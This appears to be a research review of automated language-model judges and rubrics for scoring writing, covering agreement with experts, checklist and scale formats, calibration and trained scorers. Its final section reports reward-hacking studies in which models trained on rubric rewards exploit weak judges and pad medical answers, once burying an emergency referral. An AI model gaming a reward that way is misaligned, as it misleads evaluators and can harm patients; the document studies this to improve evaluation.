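It seems plausible that readers and judges would agree more about flaws than merits, because they can point to a contradiction in the text, while two readers may be moved by different stories. If so, a rubric that mostly lists flaws might give more reliable scores.

Shaib and colleagues had three professional copy-editors mark weak passages in news articles and short answers. Depending on the pair of editors, 64% to 80% of the passages one editor marked overlapped with passages the other marked. But the editors hardly agreed on whether a text as a whole was "slop" (generic, low-quality writing that people associate with AI), with kappas of −0.12, 0.01 and 0.11.

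This is only modest evidence that flaws are easy to agree on. An editor who marks most of a text will overlap with everyone else, and the overlap figure isn't corrected for this. The editors also often marked the same passage for different reasons. Their agreement on particular faults, such as incoherence or factual error, looked reasonable on Gwet's AC1, which behaves better than kappa when a label is rare, but kappa never exceeded 0.18.

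On the Torrance-based tests, however, experts agreed more about whether a story had an original idea or a subtext than about whether it was coherent or free of clichés. This doesn't support the idea that experts find flaws easier to judge than merits. GPT-4 came closest to the experts on clichés.

Automated judges find some flaws much more reliably than others. In Nik Khah and Bahreini's experiment, judges that almost always recognised scrambled text did little better than chance at noticing that a story answered the wrong prompt. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) reports that language models can mark errors about as consistently as qualified crowd workers when the instructions define the errors in detail. Yet Shaib and colleagues found that even strong reasoning models could not reliably identify slop. Language models can also miss errors of fact and logic. In an experiment by Liu and Shah,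 described in the survey *Large language models for automated scholarly paper review* (2025), they found the single planted error in only 7 of 13 papers. Agreement with human readers also varies with the type of text. *Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026) reports correlations with human scores of about 0.8 to 0.9 for conversation and general instructions, but below 0.3 for summaries of biomedical papers.

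A detailed definition may help an automated judge assess style by giving it something specific to look for. *POLARIS* (2026), a project on training small models to write long stories, uses a rubric that scores flaws separately from merits. One criterion describes prose with so many metaphors and similes that it takes effort to read, even if each one works by itself. Professional writers can supply a standard to check the judge against. In *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (2024), a program had to find the passages that such writers had chosen to edit and name what was wrong with each. But a list of faults could make self-preference worse, because Pombal and colleagues found more of it on criteria that deduct points than on those that award them.

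There is therefore little direct evidence on how agreement differs between flaws and merits. A proper test would have the same experts and judge look for both in the same texts, with flaws and merits about equally common. Otherwise, a difference in agreement may only reflect how rare a flaw is.

### A procedure for finding the cause

Suppose a magazine wants to use an automated judge to sort submissions. Its editors choose the better story in each of 300 pairs, and the judge makes the same choice in 210 (70%). The figures in this example are invented.

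| Who wrote the two stories | Pairs | Same choice as the editors | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 100 | 70 | 70% |
| A person and a language model | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| Two language models | 100 | 90 | 90% |
| All pairs | 300 | 210 | 70% |

The 70% depends on the mix of pairs. If 240 of the 300 pairs had compared two language models and the other kinds had 30 each, the same judge would have reached 84%. The 50% matters most to a magazine worried about AI submissions.

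The next step is to find out whether that 50% comes from guessing or bias. Suppose the editors preferred the person's story in 60 of the 100 mixed pairs. A judge that guessed would agree with them on about 30 of those 60 and 20 of the other 40. This judge agrees on 10 of the 60 and all of the other 40. It chose the model's story in 90 of the 100 pairs, so it has a strong bias towards machine text or some feature common in it.

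Length is an obvious possible cause of the judge's preference for the model's stories, so the magazine looks at the mixed pairs in which the two stories differ by less than 10% in length. Trimming the longer stories instead could ruin their endings. If the judge still picks the model's story about nine times out of ten, length is not the main cause. With only 25 such pairs, though, an agreement rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 20 points, so the magazine may need to collect more.

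The magazine then runs every pair again with the stories in the opposite order. Pairs in which the judge's choice changes should go in a separate column, since those choices reflect the judge's habits rather than the stories. Running a second judge from an unrelated model family on the same pairs will show whether the bias is specific to the first judge's family. If both judges prefer the model's stories, the magazine should look for a cause in the writing.

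For that, it needs to change one thing at a time. Take this short passage:

> After the funeral, Nadia found one tub of soup in the freezer, labelled in her mother's handwriting. Before she heated it, she peeled off the label and put it in her purse.

One version adds "It was the last thing her mother would ever cook for her." The other adds a neutral detail, "The tub had once held two litres of cheap vanilla ice cream." Both sentences have 12 words, so length can't explain a difference in score. The magazine repeats this with at least 30 unpublished passages and calculates:

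effect of stating the meaning = average of (score with the stated meaning − score with the neutral detail)

The editors choose between the same two versions, mixed in with ordinary pairs so that the purpose of the test isn't obvious. If the first version scores half a point higher on average but most editors prefer the second, the judge is rewarding stated meaning when the editors don't. If the editors also prefer the first version, the judge is right to reward it. When both versions get full marks, the magazine should have the judge choose between them instead of scoring them.

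The same method works for a repeated final paragraph, an added simile or a planted contradiction. Each needs its own set of edits, because their effects can overlap. When Moëll made all the changes to a passage at once, the average loss was 5.6 points, less than the sum of the separate losses.

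## Choosing between checklists, scales, overall verdicts and trained scorers

Once a magazine knows why its judge disagrees with its editors, it can drop the rubric, have someone else write the criteria, correct the scores against marks from people, or train a separate model to score the stories. The best choice depends on the error. Adding a point to every score fixes a judge that marks every story a point too low, but it doesn't help if the judge ranks the wrong stories higher. Most experiments comparing these options used judges from 2024 or early 2025, so the differences between methods are more informative than the scores themselves.

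### Whether a rubric helps

In 2024, Murugadoss and colleagues found that giving language models more detailed scoring instructions did little to improve their agreement with human scores on 34 criteria, such as coherence and surprise. The correlation between GPT-4 Turbo's scores and the human scores was 0.414 when the prompt mentioned only quality, 0.468 when it named the criterion, and 0.469 when it also defined the criterion and described each level of the scale. Definitions raised the correlation for some smaller models (from 0.294 to 0.352 for Llama 3 8B) and lowered it for others (from 0.367 to 0.334 for Phi-3 Medium).

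Later results, such as those from LongJudgeBench, suggest that a rubric helps most when it contains information the judge could not have guessed, such as the subtopics a particular report should cover. Definitions may also help a judge set the levels of a scale. Murugadoss and colleagues found the largest gains on two collections of stories, where correlations rose from 0.26 to 0.32 and from 0.27 to 0.34. The rubric in LongJudgeBench hardly helped with stories, perhaps because its judges chose between two texts and had no scale to interpret.

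In *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025) tested whether model judges need a checklist every time. GPT-4o wrote yes/no questions in six ways. Five used different prompts: a baseline, one asking for half as many questions, one asking for one and a half times as many, one asking for questions that anticipate the right answer, and one from earlier research. In the sixth, GPT-4o criticized and revised its own list. Eight judges, GPT-4o and seven smaller models, answered the questions and then gave a verdict on the text. The study did not add the answers into a score, so it tested checklists as an aid to an overall verdict.

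Each judge first evaluated every text or pair ten times without a checklist. In the selective version, it then used a checklist only if those verdicts varied, for instance if it chose one answer seven times and the other three. On 885 pairs of chatbot answers, selective use made a statistically significant difference in 20 of the 48 combinations of judge and method. About two would be significant by chance if it had no effect. Furuhashi and colleagues conclude that selective use can help. Using no checklist gave the worst result for six of the eight judges.

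When the judges scored single answers from 1 to 5, using checklists selectively made no significant difference in any of the 48 combinations. This is only weak evidence that checklists don't help with scores, because the test had just 250 answers and the three specialists who scored them often disagreed (their scores correlated at 0.35 on the easier tasks and 0.52 on the harder ones). No single way of writing the checklist was best in every case. Both data sets test how well a chatbot follows instructions, so neither shows whether a checklist would bring a judge closer to an editor's view of a story.

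Furuhashi and colleagues also removed questions one at a time to see which removals brought the smallest judge's scores closer to the human scores. In the checklists that had reduced agreement, about 40% of the questions seemed to lower it, although most of these looked reasonable and many matched questions that people had written. The researchers suggest that the human scores may be inconsistent. Chance could also explain this, since a judge's scores vary from run to run, and removing a question with no effect would appear to help almost half the time. A reasonable question can also actually lower agreement if readers care little about the answer, like the criterion that gave the library letter's redraft a point for "however".

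### Checklist, scale or single score

*From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) compared three formats on the same texts. A language model acting as judge gave one overall score, scored each trait on a scale, or answered yes/no questions. The table shows the quadratic weighted kappa with human scores, averaged over four judges (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two sizes of Llama 3.1).

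| Texts | Human score | One overall score | Scale for each trait | Yes/no checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School essays (ASAP 2.0) | Overall | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| Summaries | Overall | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| English learners' essays (DREsS) | Sum of traits | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Short texts written from data | Sum of ratings | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.58 |

Trait scales did best on essays, and checklists did best on the shorter texts. The 0.13 is doubtful because the two Llama judges have identical results, which may be a copying error. Some of the low kappas may come from strict scoring rather than poor ranking, since a checklist can make a judge stricter if each question requires something specific.

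Yes/no questions have other advantages. A writer can see which ones a text failed, and Pombal and colleagues found that judges showed less self-preference when answering them than when choosing between two texts. In *ResearchRubrics*, Sharma and colleagues found that automated judges agreed with people more often on yes/no verdicts than on verdicts with a middle option. Even on yes/no verdicts, though, agreement was at least 12 to 17 points below the best agreement among people. A yes/no question also gives the same point to a passable argument and a brilliant one, so it works best for things that are either there or not, such as a source or a required heading.

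### Who writes the criteria

In WritingBench, a language model writes five criteria specific to each request, each with a name, a description and an explanation of what different scores mean. The judge then scores the text on one criterion at a time and gives a reason for each score. ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the requests and added requirements for style, format and length. Thirty annotators then collected source material such as financial statements, and five experts revised unclear or unrealistic requests and cut irrelevant passages from the material.

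To make scoring cheaper, Wu and colleagues trained a critic, a small model that applies the criteria in place of a large one. They started from Qwen2.5-7B and trained it on 50,000 examples collected with language models, so the critic probably learned to imitate other automated judges more than expert readers. The table shows how often each method agreed with the five trained annotators who compared responses to 300 requests.

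| Criteria | ChatGPT-4o as judge | Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge | Trained critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| One general set, by experts | 69% | 65% | not tested |
| One set for each field, by experts | 40% | 59% | not tested |
| Five criteria for each request, by a model | 79% | 87% | 83% |

Criteria written for each request clearly did best, but this does not show that models write better criteria than experts do. The experts' criteria had to fit hundreds of different requests, while the model wrote criteria for one request at a time. The annotators also chose the better response with the request's requirements in mind, so criteria that repeat those requirements should match their choices well, but might match an editor's overall judgment less well. Annotators could call a tie, which may partly explain the 40%.

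The critic's 83% is close to the results of the much larger judges, with a margin of error of about four points on 300 requests. But Wu and colleagues capped the critic's input at 2,048 tokens, while the models could write up to 16,000. If the cap applied to the texts, the critic scored the longest ones without their endings.

As further validation, Wu and colleagues had the critic pick the better half of 24,000 training examples and trained two models on that half. The two models averaged 8.49 on WritingBench, against 8.46 and 8.45 for versions trained on all the examples. The same critic gave these scores. On another benchmark, one model gained 0.01 points and the other gained nothing. Half the data was therefore enough, but a random half might have done as well, so these results can't show that the critic picked the better half.

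People who request a piece of writing rarely state everything a good reader wants from it. Someone who asks for a talk on coffee and research productivity probably also wants a strong opening and a clear research question. *EvalAgent* (Wadhwa, Sprague and colleagues, 2025) searches the web for these unstated criteria. A language model turns the request into questions like "what are the key components of an academic talk", searches for them, and rates the pages it finds for expertise and relevance. It answers each question from the five best pages, merges the answers into a list of criteria, and fits them to the request. One criterion it produced for a fight scene was to vary the pacing.

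To test the lists, the researchers counted how many criteria from people they covered:

recall = human criteria covered by the list / all human criteria

Criteria from the web covered 50% of the human criteria on average, while a list of 30 that a model wrote without searching covered 62%. The two lists together covered 74%, compared with 69% for a list of 60 that a model wrote on its own. On fiction, where the human criteria came from the Torrance-based tests, the combined list covered 62% and the model's list of 60 covered 54%. That is a difference of about one test if all 14 were counted, and the combined list was also longer (69 criteria against 60).

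Recall does not fall when a list contains irrelevant criteria. If all 69 criteria counted equally, those experts care about could make up a small part of the total. People rated the web criteria as less obvious than the model's own, which was the aim, but also as slightly less useful (2.46 against 2.67 out of 3). Wadhwa and colleagues compare the search to a novice looking for advice. Such advice is probably good on the conventions of a talk or a cover letter, but an editor may value things in a story that no guide mentions. The experiment did not test whether scores based on the longer lists agree better with experts.

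Siro and colleagues measured the opposite, the share of a model's criteria that correspond to human ones. Five models wrote five to eight criteria for each collection of texts. Averaged over models and prompts, about 85% of the criteria corresponded to human ones for conversations and general instructions, 68% for biomedical summaries and 55% for news summaries. But a model can name the right quality and still score it differently from people. The models matched their own earlier scores much better than human scores, so a model that applies its criteria consistently may still repeat the same errors.

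Subject knowledge can make criteria more specific. In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026), criteria based on such knowledge raised agreement among judges by 22% in education and 27% in academic work, but lowered it in more subjective fields. In the same study, giving judges only the structure of a shared rubric restored 62% of their total agreement, so judges can agree partly because they use the same structure.

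Agreement among judges may be more useful for choosing which criteria to delete than for rewording them. *Agreement Without Alignment* found that clearer wording did not bring judges closer to people, but that CalibratedRubric, a method that removes criteria on which judges disagree, raised agreement with human labels on one benchmark. If judges are guessing about a criterion, deleting it removes noise, while rewriting it may only lead them all to the same misreading.

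### Matching scores to human levels

Hong and colleagues developed Rulers, a method that keeps the criteria fixed, requires evidence, and then adjusts the scores to a human scale. A language model first turns the rubric into a checklist with descriptions of each score level and rules about evidence. The program saves this checklist and uses it for every essay, so the judge can't reinterpret the rubric each time.

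The judge then answers each item with 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (clearly present) and cites evidence from the text. The program checks the citation, for example by confirming that a quoted sentence really appears in the essay. For a trait with n items, it adds up the answers d and divides by the highest possible total:

trait score = Σd / (2n)

It then converts the result to the trait's scale. The last step, calibration, uses 200 texts that people have already scored. A regression fitted to these texts combines the trait scores to predict the human score. The program then ranks a new text's combined score among those of the 200 and gives the text the human score at the same rank. For example, if people gave the lowest 30% of the calibration texts a 1 or 2 and the next 40% a 3, a new text whose combined score is higher than those of half the calibration texts gets a 3.

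The table shows kappas for GPT-4o mini. Hong and colleagues also calibrated the simpler methods on the same number of texts, to test how much calibration helps without the rest of Rulers.

| Texts | One overall score | Overall score, calibrated | Yes/no checklist, calibrated | Rulers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School essays | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Summaries | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| English learners' essays | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.53 |
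| Short texts written from data | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.61 |

After calibration, the overall score and the checklist perform almost equally well on all four kinds of text, so their earlier differences came mostly from how strict each was. For someone with 200 marked texts, the choice between these two formats matters less than whether to calibrate.

Rulers still does much better on essays, and Hong and colleagues conclude that calibration alone can't explain this. But Rulers also gave the regression several trait scores, while each simpler method gave it only one final score, so the regression could estimate how much each trait counted for the markers only when it was used with Rulers. The researchers kept the regression whenever they tested the method with parts removed. Calibrating ordinary trait scores in the same way would show how much the fixed checklist adds. The simpler methods may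 also have had weak prompts. Llama 3.1 70B reached a kappa of only 0.48 in this comparison with one overall score, while Kucia and colleagues got 0.60 from it on the same collection of school essays.

Dropping the evidence requirement lowered kappa by 0.02 to 0.05, a difference that could be due to chance. The requirement may be useful mainly because a teacher can look up the quotation and see whether the judge misread the essay.

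Calibration suits grades and pass marks, where the level of a score matters. Matching ranks to human scores can't improve the order of the texts, but the regression can if it combines several trait scores. Calibration also depends on the texts used to set it, so it may no longer fit if next year's students write better essays. Any habit the markers share, such as favoring long essays, becomes part of the standard because their scores are the target.

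### Training a scorer

A company that scores millions of texts may prefer a small trained model to a large judge. Ren, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *From Coarse to Fine*, trained one without human preferences. They had DeepSeek-R1 answer each writing request twice, once with all the request's requirements and once with some removed. The scorer, based on Qwen2.5-7B, learned with the Bradley–Terry method to score the answer to the full request higher.

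They built the test in a similar way. For each request with five requirements, DeepSeek-R1 wrote one answer with all five in the prompt, one with four, and so on down to one. The "correct" ranking orders the answers by the number of requirements in the prompt. Three annotators with computer science backgrounds also ranked the answers.

| Who ranked the five answers | Kendall's τ with the correct ranking | Rankings with no mistakes |
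|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 0.957 | 79.4% |
| Trained 7B scorer | 0.946 | 78.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, untrained | 0.936 | 78.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 0.854 | 60.9% |
| Writing-Critic-7B | 0.806 | 42.7% |

The trained scorer did nearly as well as the annotators and much better than the model it started from. It did about as well as an untrained judge ten times its size, so its main advantage is that it takes less compute to run. Writing-Critic-7B, which appears to be WritingBench's critic, scored lower than the untrained 7B model, although it agreed with annotators 83% of the time on WritingBench. When GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the answers instead, the trained scorer's τ was still above 0.91.

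These figures measure adherence, which is how fully a text meets the stated requirements. No one asked the annotators' opinion to decide which answers were best, since the number of requirements in the prompt settled the order. Suppose someone asks for a short speech for the retirement of Maureen, a bus driver, and wants it to mention her route and her 31 years of service, ask a question and end with "Cheers". Here are two (invented) answers:

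> Maureen has driven route 14 for 31 years. We won't forget her dedication, and we wish her every happiness.

> For 31 years, Maureen waited for anyone she could see running. That is why the 14 was always late, and why half its passengers are here tonight.

The first speech meets all four requirements. The second has no question and no "Cheers", so a scorer that has learned only to check whether requirements are met should rank it lower, though most people at the party would probably rather hear it. A writer could add the two missing pieces in a few seconds, but the requirements wouldn't help anyone turn the first speech into the second. The test also never compares two answers to the same full request, which matters most when both writers are good at following instructions.

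Adherence to requirements also seems easier to judge than clarity. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) compared three automated judges with experts on 100 samples. The judges agreed with the experts 78% to 84% of the time on which text better addressed the requirements, but only 50% to 66% of the time on which was more clearly executed. When the judges assessed single rubric items, however, they agreed with only 22% to 49% of the experts' decisions that an item was satisfied, perhaps because the judges gave no credit for partly met requirements.

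A trained scorer's judgments depend on its training examples. One reward model was trained on professional writers' edits, and LitBench's reward models were trained on Reddit users' votes. A scorer trained on examples with dropped requirements would suit a company that checks whether product descriptions follow a brief. The magazine would do better to train on its editors' own choices, if it has thousands of them. If it has only a few hundred, it should probably keep them for testing a judge it already has.

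| Option | What it suits | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict without a rubric | Choices between two texts when experts find their reasons hard to put into words | The judge's own preferences, such as for machine text, are hard to see |
| Yes/no checklist | Facts, sources and requirements that are either present or absent | A weak passage and an excellent one earn the same point |
| Scale for each trait | Essays, and feedback to writers | The judge may be too strict, or give nearly every text the top score |
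| Criteria that a model writes for each request | Large sets of varied tasks with detailed instructions | The criteria may repeat the request and leave out what experts value |
| Criteria from published advice | Writing with established conventions, such as talks and reports | Long lists of standard advice can outweigh what matters most |
| Calibration on human scores | Grades and pass marks, with about 200 marked texts of the same kind | New writers or tasks make the adjustment wrong, and it copies the markers' habits |
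| Scorer trained on dropped requirements | Cheap checks on whether texts follow a brief | It has little basis for choosing between texts that all follow the brief |
| Scorer trained on experts' choices or edits | One kind of writing, with thousands of examples | It may learn a few people's tastes, or signs of who wrote the text |

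## Why a rubric reward can rise while quality falls

Almost all the agreement figures so far come from texts that nobody had optimised for the judge's score. Training on that score changes the texts, so a figure measured beforehand may not hold afterwards. Suppose that, before this training, 1% of a model's answers are padded with loosely related advice. The judge always prefers a padded answer to an unpadded one, and expert readers always disagree. On all other pairs, the judge agrees with the experts 90% of the time. Only about 2% of randomly drawn pairs compare a padded answer with an unpadded one, so overall agreement is about 88%.

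Now the model trains on this judge's score, and each step raises the odds of a padded answer by 5%. After about 94 steps, half the answers are padded and the judge's agreement with the experts has fallen to 45%. After 200 steps, 99% are padded and agreement has risen back to 89%, because nearly every pair now compares two padded answers. A researcher who tested the judge only on the trained model's answers would miss the problem. Comparing them with the original model's answers would reveal it, because the judge will nearly always prefer the trained model's answers and the experts the original's.

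Researchers call it reward hacking when a reward rises while the quality it stands for stays flat or falls. With a rubric reward, this can happen because the judge credits criteria that the text doesn't meet, because the rubric omits something that matters, or because points for easy criteria offset a missed essential one in a weighted sum. The experiments on these mechanisms mainly concern medicine, science and chat. Language models made most of the quality judgments, so the results are only indirect evidence about expert readers.

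### The judge credits criteria that a text does not meet

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, on 12,519 medical and 19,806 science prompts, each with its own rubric. They trained it twice in each domain, once with rewards from a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and once with rewards from a strong judge (GPT-OSS-120B), and kept all other settings the same.

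A panel of three larger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, checked the rewards but had no influence on training. On the untrained model's answers, GPT-4o-mini's verdicts matched the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B matched it on 92% in both domains. Every 25 training steps, the panel applied the rubrics to the current model's answers to 300 test prompts. The researchers then looked at the newly credited criteria, which the training judge marked as met at this check but not at the previous one:

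share of false credits = Σ(w × N × J) / Σ(w × N)

Here w is a criterion's weight, N is 1 if the criterion is newly credited, and J is 1 if all three panel members say the text doesn't meet it. A credit counts as valid if even one panel member accepts it, so the measure tends to be too low.

| Training judge | False credits in medicine | False credits in science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
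| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

The 39% is compatible with the judge matching the panel on 83% of criteria, because the untrained model met only about 29% of the medical criteria by weight, so most of the judge's correct verdicts were "not met". False credits made up 10% of all its verdicts, but roughly three in ten of the criteria it credited. The second rate is the one that matters for training, because training rewards credited criteria.

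The rise to 65% doesn't prove that the model was learning to exploit the judge. Once a model has learned the easier criteria, it has fewer real improvements left to make, so false credits form a larger share of the new ones even if their number stays the same. The panel's scores are better evidence of exploitation. In the medical run with the weak judge, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then fell to 0.36 by step 450, while the training judge's score kept rising.

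HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, gave a similar result. With the weak judge, the model's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of the gain. With the strong judge, it reached 0.319 and stayed near that level. Both models ended above their starting point, but the one trained with the weak judge improved much less. The problem was no smaller in larger models. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the weak-judge medical run with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the share of false credits again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

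GPT-5.4 wrote an explanation for each of 53,447 false credits, and a smaller model sorted the explanations. In 36.0% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. In 34.6%, the judge gave credit for something the answer did not state. In the other 29.4%, it accepted a statement that was on the right topic but didn't make the specific point required. The proportions were nearly the same for both training judges, although the weak one made about seven times as many of these errors. Splitting a criterion such as "recommends a scan and explains why it is urgent" in two would prevent the most common error, but an answer could then earn half the points by explaining why a scan is urgent without recommending one.

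The panel is only a stand-in for experts. Compared with medical experts on about 3,200 verdicts, the three panel members had macro F1 scores of 0.80 to 0.81. GPT-OSS-120B, the strong training judge, matched the experts about as well, at 0.80, while GPT-4o-mini scored 0.76. The panel rejected 15% to 21% of the strong judge's new credits, but experts might have agreed with either the panel or the judge in those cases.

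Running three large judges throughout training is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a check that needs no judge. They put the rubric in the model's instructions, have it write answers, and calculate how much more probable it finds those answers with the rubric in view than without it:

gap = average of [ln P(answer | prompt and rubric) − ln P(answer | prompt)] / number of tokens

The gap shrinks as the model learns to meet the rubric's criteria without seeing the rubric. In both weak-judge runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked, so a developer could use it to decide when to stop training. The training judge's score didn't show when to stop. But the check can't reveal a fault in the rubric, because it measures only how closely the model follows the rubric.

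### The rubric omits what matters

Even a judge that applies every criterion correctly can only reward what the rubric mentions. Mahmoud and colleagues tested for this problem by comparing the original model's answers to 500 prompts with those of the medical model trained with the strong judge. The panel of three models chose the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but chose the original model's on 78.4% when it judged without them.

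The judges without rubrics also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several dimensions. The changes below come from unrounded averages.

| Dimension | Original model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
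| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The trained model improved only on completeness, and its answers grew from an average of 2,086 characters to 5,778. The rubrics help explain why. When a language model sorted 12,956 of their criteria, 90.2% of the weight was for things an answer should contain, such as a particular fact, a list of symptoms or advice to see a doctor. Only 8.6% was for avoiding errors or unwanted content. Training raised the share of "contain" criteria that the answers met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of "avoid" criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

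The rubric score rose by 13.5 points, and the "contain" criteria account for nearly all of that (0.902 × 14.9 = 13.4). If the trained model had failed every "avoid" criterion, it would have lost only 4.4 points (0.086 × 51.6), a third of what it gained. Giving the "avoid" criteria more weight would help, but Mahmoud and colleagues point out that listing what an answer should include is much easier than listing all the ways it can be bloated, misleading or slightly false. Somebody usually has to see a fault before they can write a criterion against it, as with the library letter's redraft.

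The instructions to the judges probably made the reversal larger. The researchers told the judges without rubrics to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. They also tied the rating for factual correctness to the number of errors, so a long answer gets a lower rating than a short one with the same error rate. Among answers to the same prompt from different stages of training, those that met more of the "contain" criteria had more wrong claims (a correlation of 0.20), but the share of claims that were wrong hardly changed (a correlation of −0.01). The fall in the factual correctness rating therefore doesn't show that a larger share of the model's claims became wrong, though more wrong claims can still do a patient more harm.

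The reversal was also milder on HealthBench's prompts. There, the overall rating fell by only 0.24, and the judges without rubrics preferred the original on 57% of the 718 prompts where neither comparison was a tie. The trained model's answers to those prompts were shorter, at 3,444 characters.

A stronger training judge reduced this problem too. In medicine, the overall rating fell by 2.26 with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. Each result comes from a single training run, and the link between the "contain" criteria and lower quality is only a correlation. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest testing it directly by changing the weights or adding criteria that penalize specific faults.

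### A weighted sum lets easy criteria pay for a missed essential one

Suppose a rubric for an opinion article has ten criteria of equal weight. One asks for a sound argument, and the others ask for things like a clear headline, a statistic and a quotation. A draft that meets every criterion except the sound argument scores 0.9. A draft that has a sound argument and meets five of the other criteria scores 0.6. Most editors would rather work with the second draft, because adding a quotation is easier than fixing an unsound argument.

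If the argument is worth w points and the other criteria one point each, the first draft earns 9 points and the second earns w + 5, so giving the argument more weight puts the second draft ahead only if w is greater than 4. Doubling or tripling the weight would not be enough. In training, the difficulty of each criterion also matters. A model that can always add a quotation but only occasionally builds a sound argument will raise its score faster by adding quotations.

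*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests this mechanism on medical advice. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B in three runs, using a weighted sum of criteria as the reward. They gave its answers to HealthBench prompts two scores, coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on detailed criteria specific to each prompt, which resemble the criteria used in training. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of criteria that physicians had agreed on and the researchers kept out of training, such as whether the answer makes an emergency referral clear.

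Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The average answer grew from about 3,000 characters to 11,700. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", a trained model replied with 10,890 characters. The reply failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was to avoid burying the referral in too much text.

The researchers could see this incentive before any training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recalculated the reward on a 100-point scale. Naming one more item from the checklist, without any analysis, raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, no more than a harmless paraphrase changed it. Recommending a risky and unnecessary test did not lower the reward. Dropping the main advice and naming one extra item could therefore raise an answer's reward. Anyone with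 a rubric and a judge can run this kind of test, and it costs far less than a training run.

The proposed remedy is to group criteria that belong together and give credit for a group only if the text meets all of them:

R = Σ(W × Πq) / ΣW

Here q is 1 if the text meets a criterion (or avoids the fault that the criterion describes) and 0 if it doesn't. Πq is the product of these values within a group, so a single 0 makes it 0. W is the total weight of the criteria in the group, ignoring minus signs, and the sums are over the groups.

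Suppose six of the article's ten criteria concern the argument and four concern presentation, and a draft that fails any argument criterion loses all six argument points. The first draft fails only the criterion for soundness, so it scores 0.4. If the second draft meets exactly the six argument criteria, it still scores 0.6 and now wins. But the rule is harsh, because if the second draft had met five argument criteria and one presentation criterion instead, it would score only 0.1.

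Grouping also changes how much a model gains by learning one more criterion. In the plain sum, going from never to always meeting a criterion adds 0.1 to the expected reward. In the group of six, it adds 0.6 times the probability that the model meets the other five. If the model meets each of those half the time, independently, the gain is 0.6 × 0.5⁵, or about 0.02, but if it meets each 90% of the time, the gain is about 0.35. The model therefore gains very little from learning an easy criterion in isolation, and much more from learning the last one missing from a nearly complete argument.

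In the full version of the method, a language model also rewrites each group as a short paragraph and adds a failure clause, such as "fails if it presents the situation as non-urgent". The judge then gives one verdict per paragraph. The table compares the full version with simpler changes to the reward. Each trained result averages three runs.

| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
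|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria given triple weight | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, maximum length halved | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum plus a criterion for staying on the question | 34.2 | 33.7 |
| Same criteria in groups, word for word | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall score for the whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 |
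| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Rewritten groups plus the extra criterion | 43.1 | 35.3 |

Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 lost points, so the weighted sum probably caused part of the loss. Having the judge read the whole checklist and give one overall score worked at least as well, as it had in the training experiments by Gunjal and colleagues. The benefit may therefore come less from the all-or-nothing rule than from no longer rewarding each criterion separately. Merging all the criteria into a single all-or-nothing group gave similar appropriateness (36.9) but lower coverage. Training works by comparing answers to the same prompt, and with the single group, about two-thirds of those sets of answers had identical rewards.

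Adding the one extra criterion recovered almost as much as grouping did, so omission was probably a cause too. The researchers caution that this criterion is nearly the same as the physicians' criteria, so adding it is an easy way to improve on this particular test. Even with both changes, the trained model remained 11 points below the untrained one. Stopping early would not have avoided the problem, because in a repeat of the weighted-sum runs, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 of 300 steps.

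When the researchers instead trained the model to imitate the answers with the highest rubric score among six candidates, its appropriateness rose to 66.3. This suggests that rubric scores can be safer as a way to choose among existing answers than as a reward to maximise, although the result also depends on how good the available answers were.

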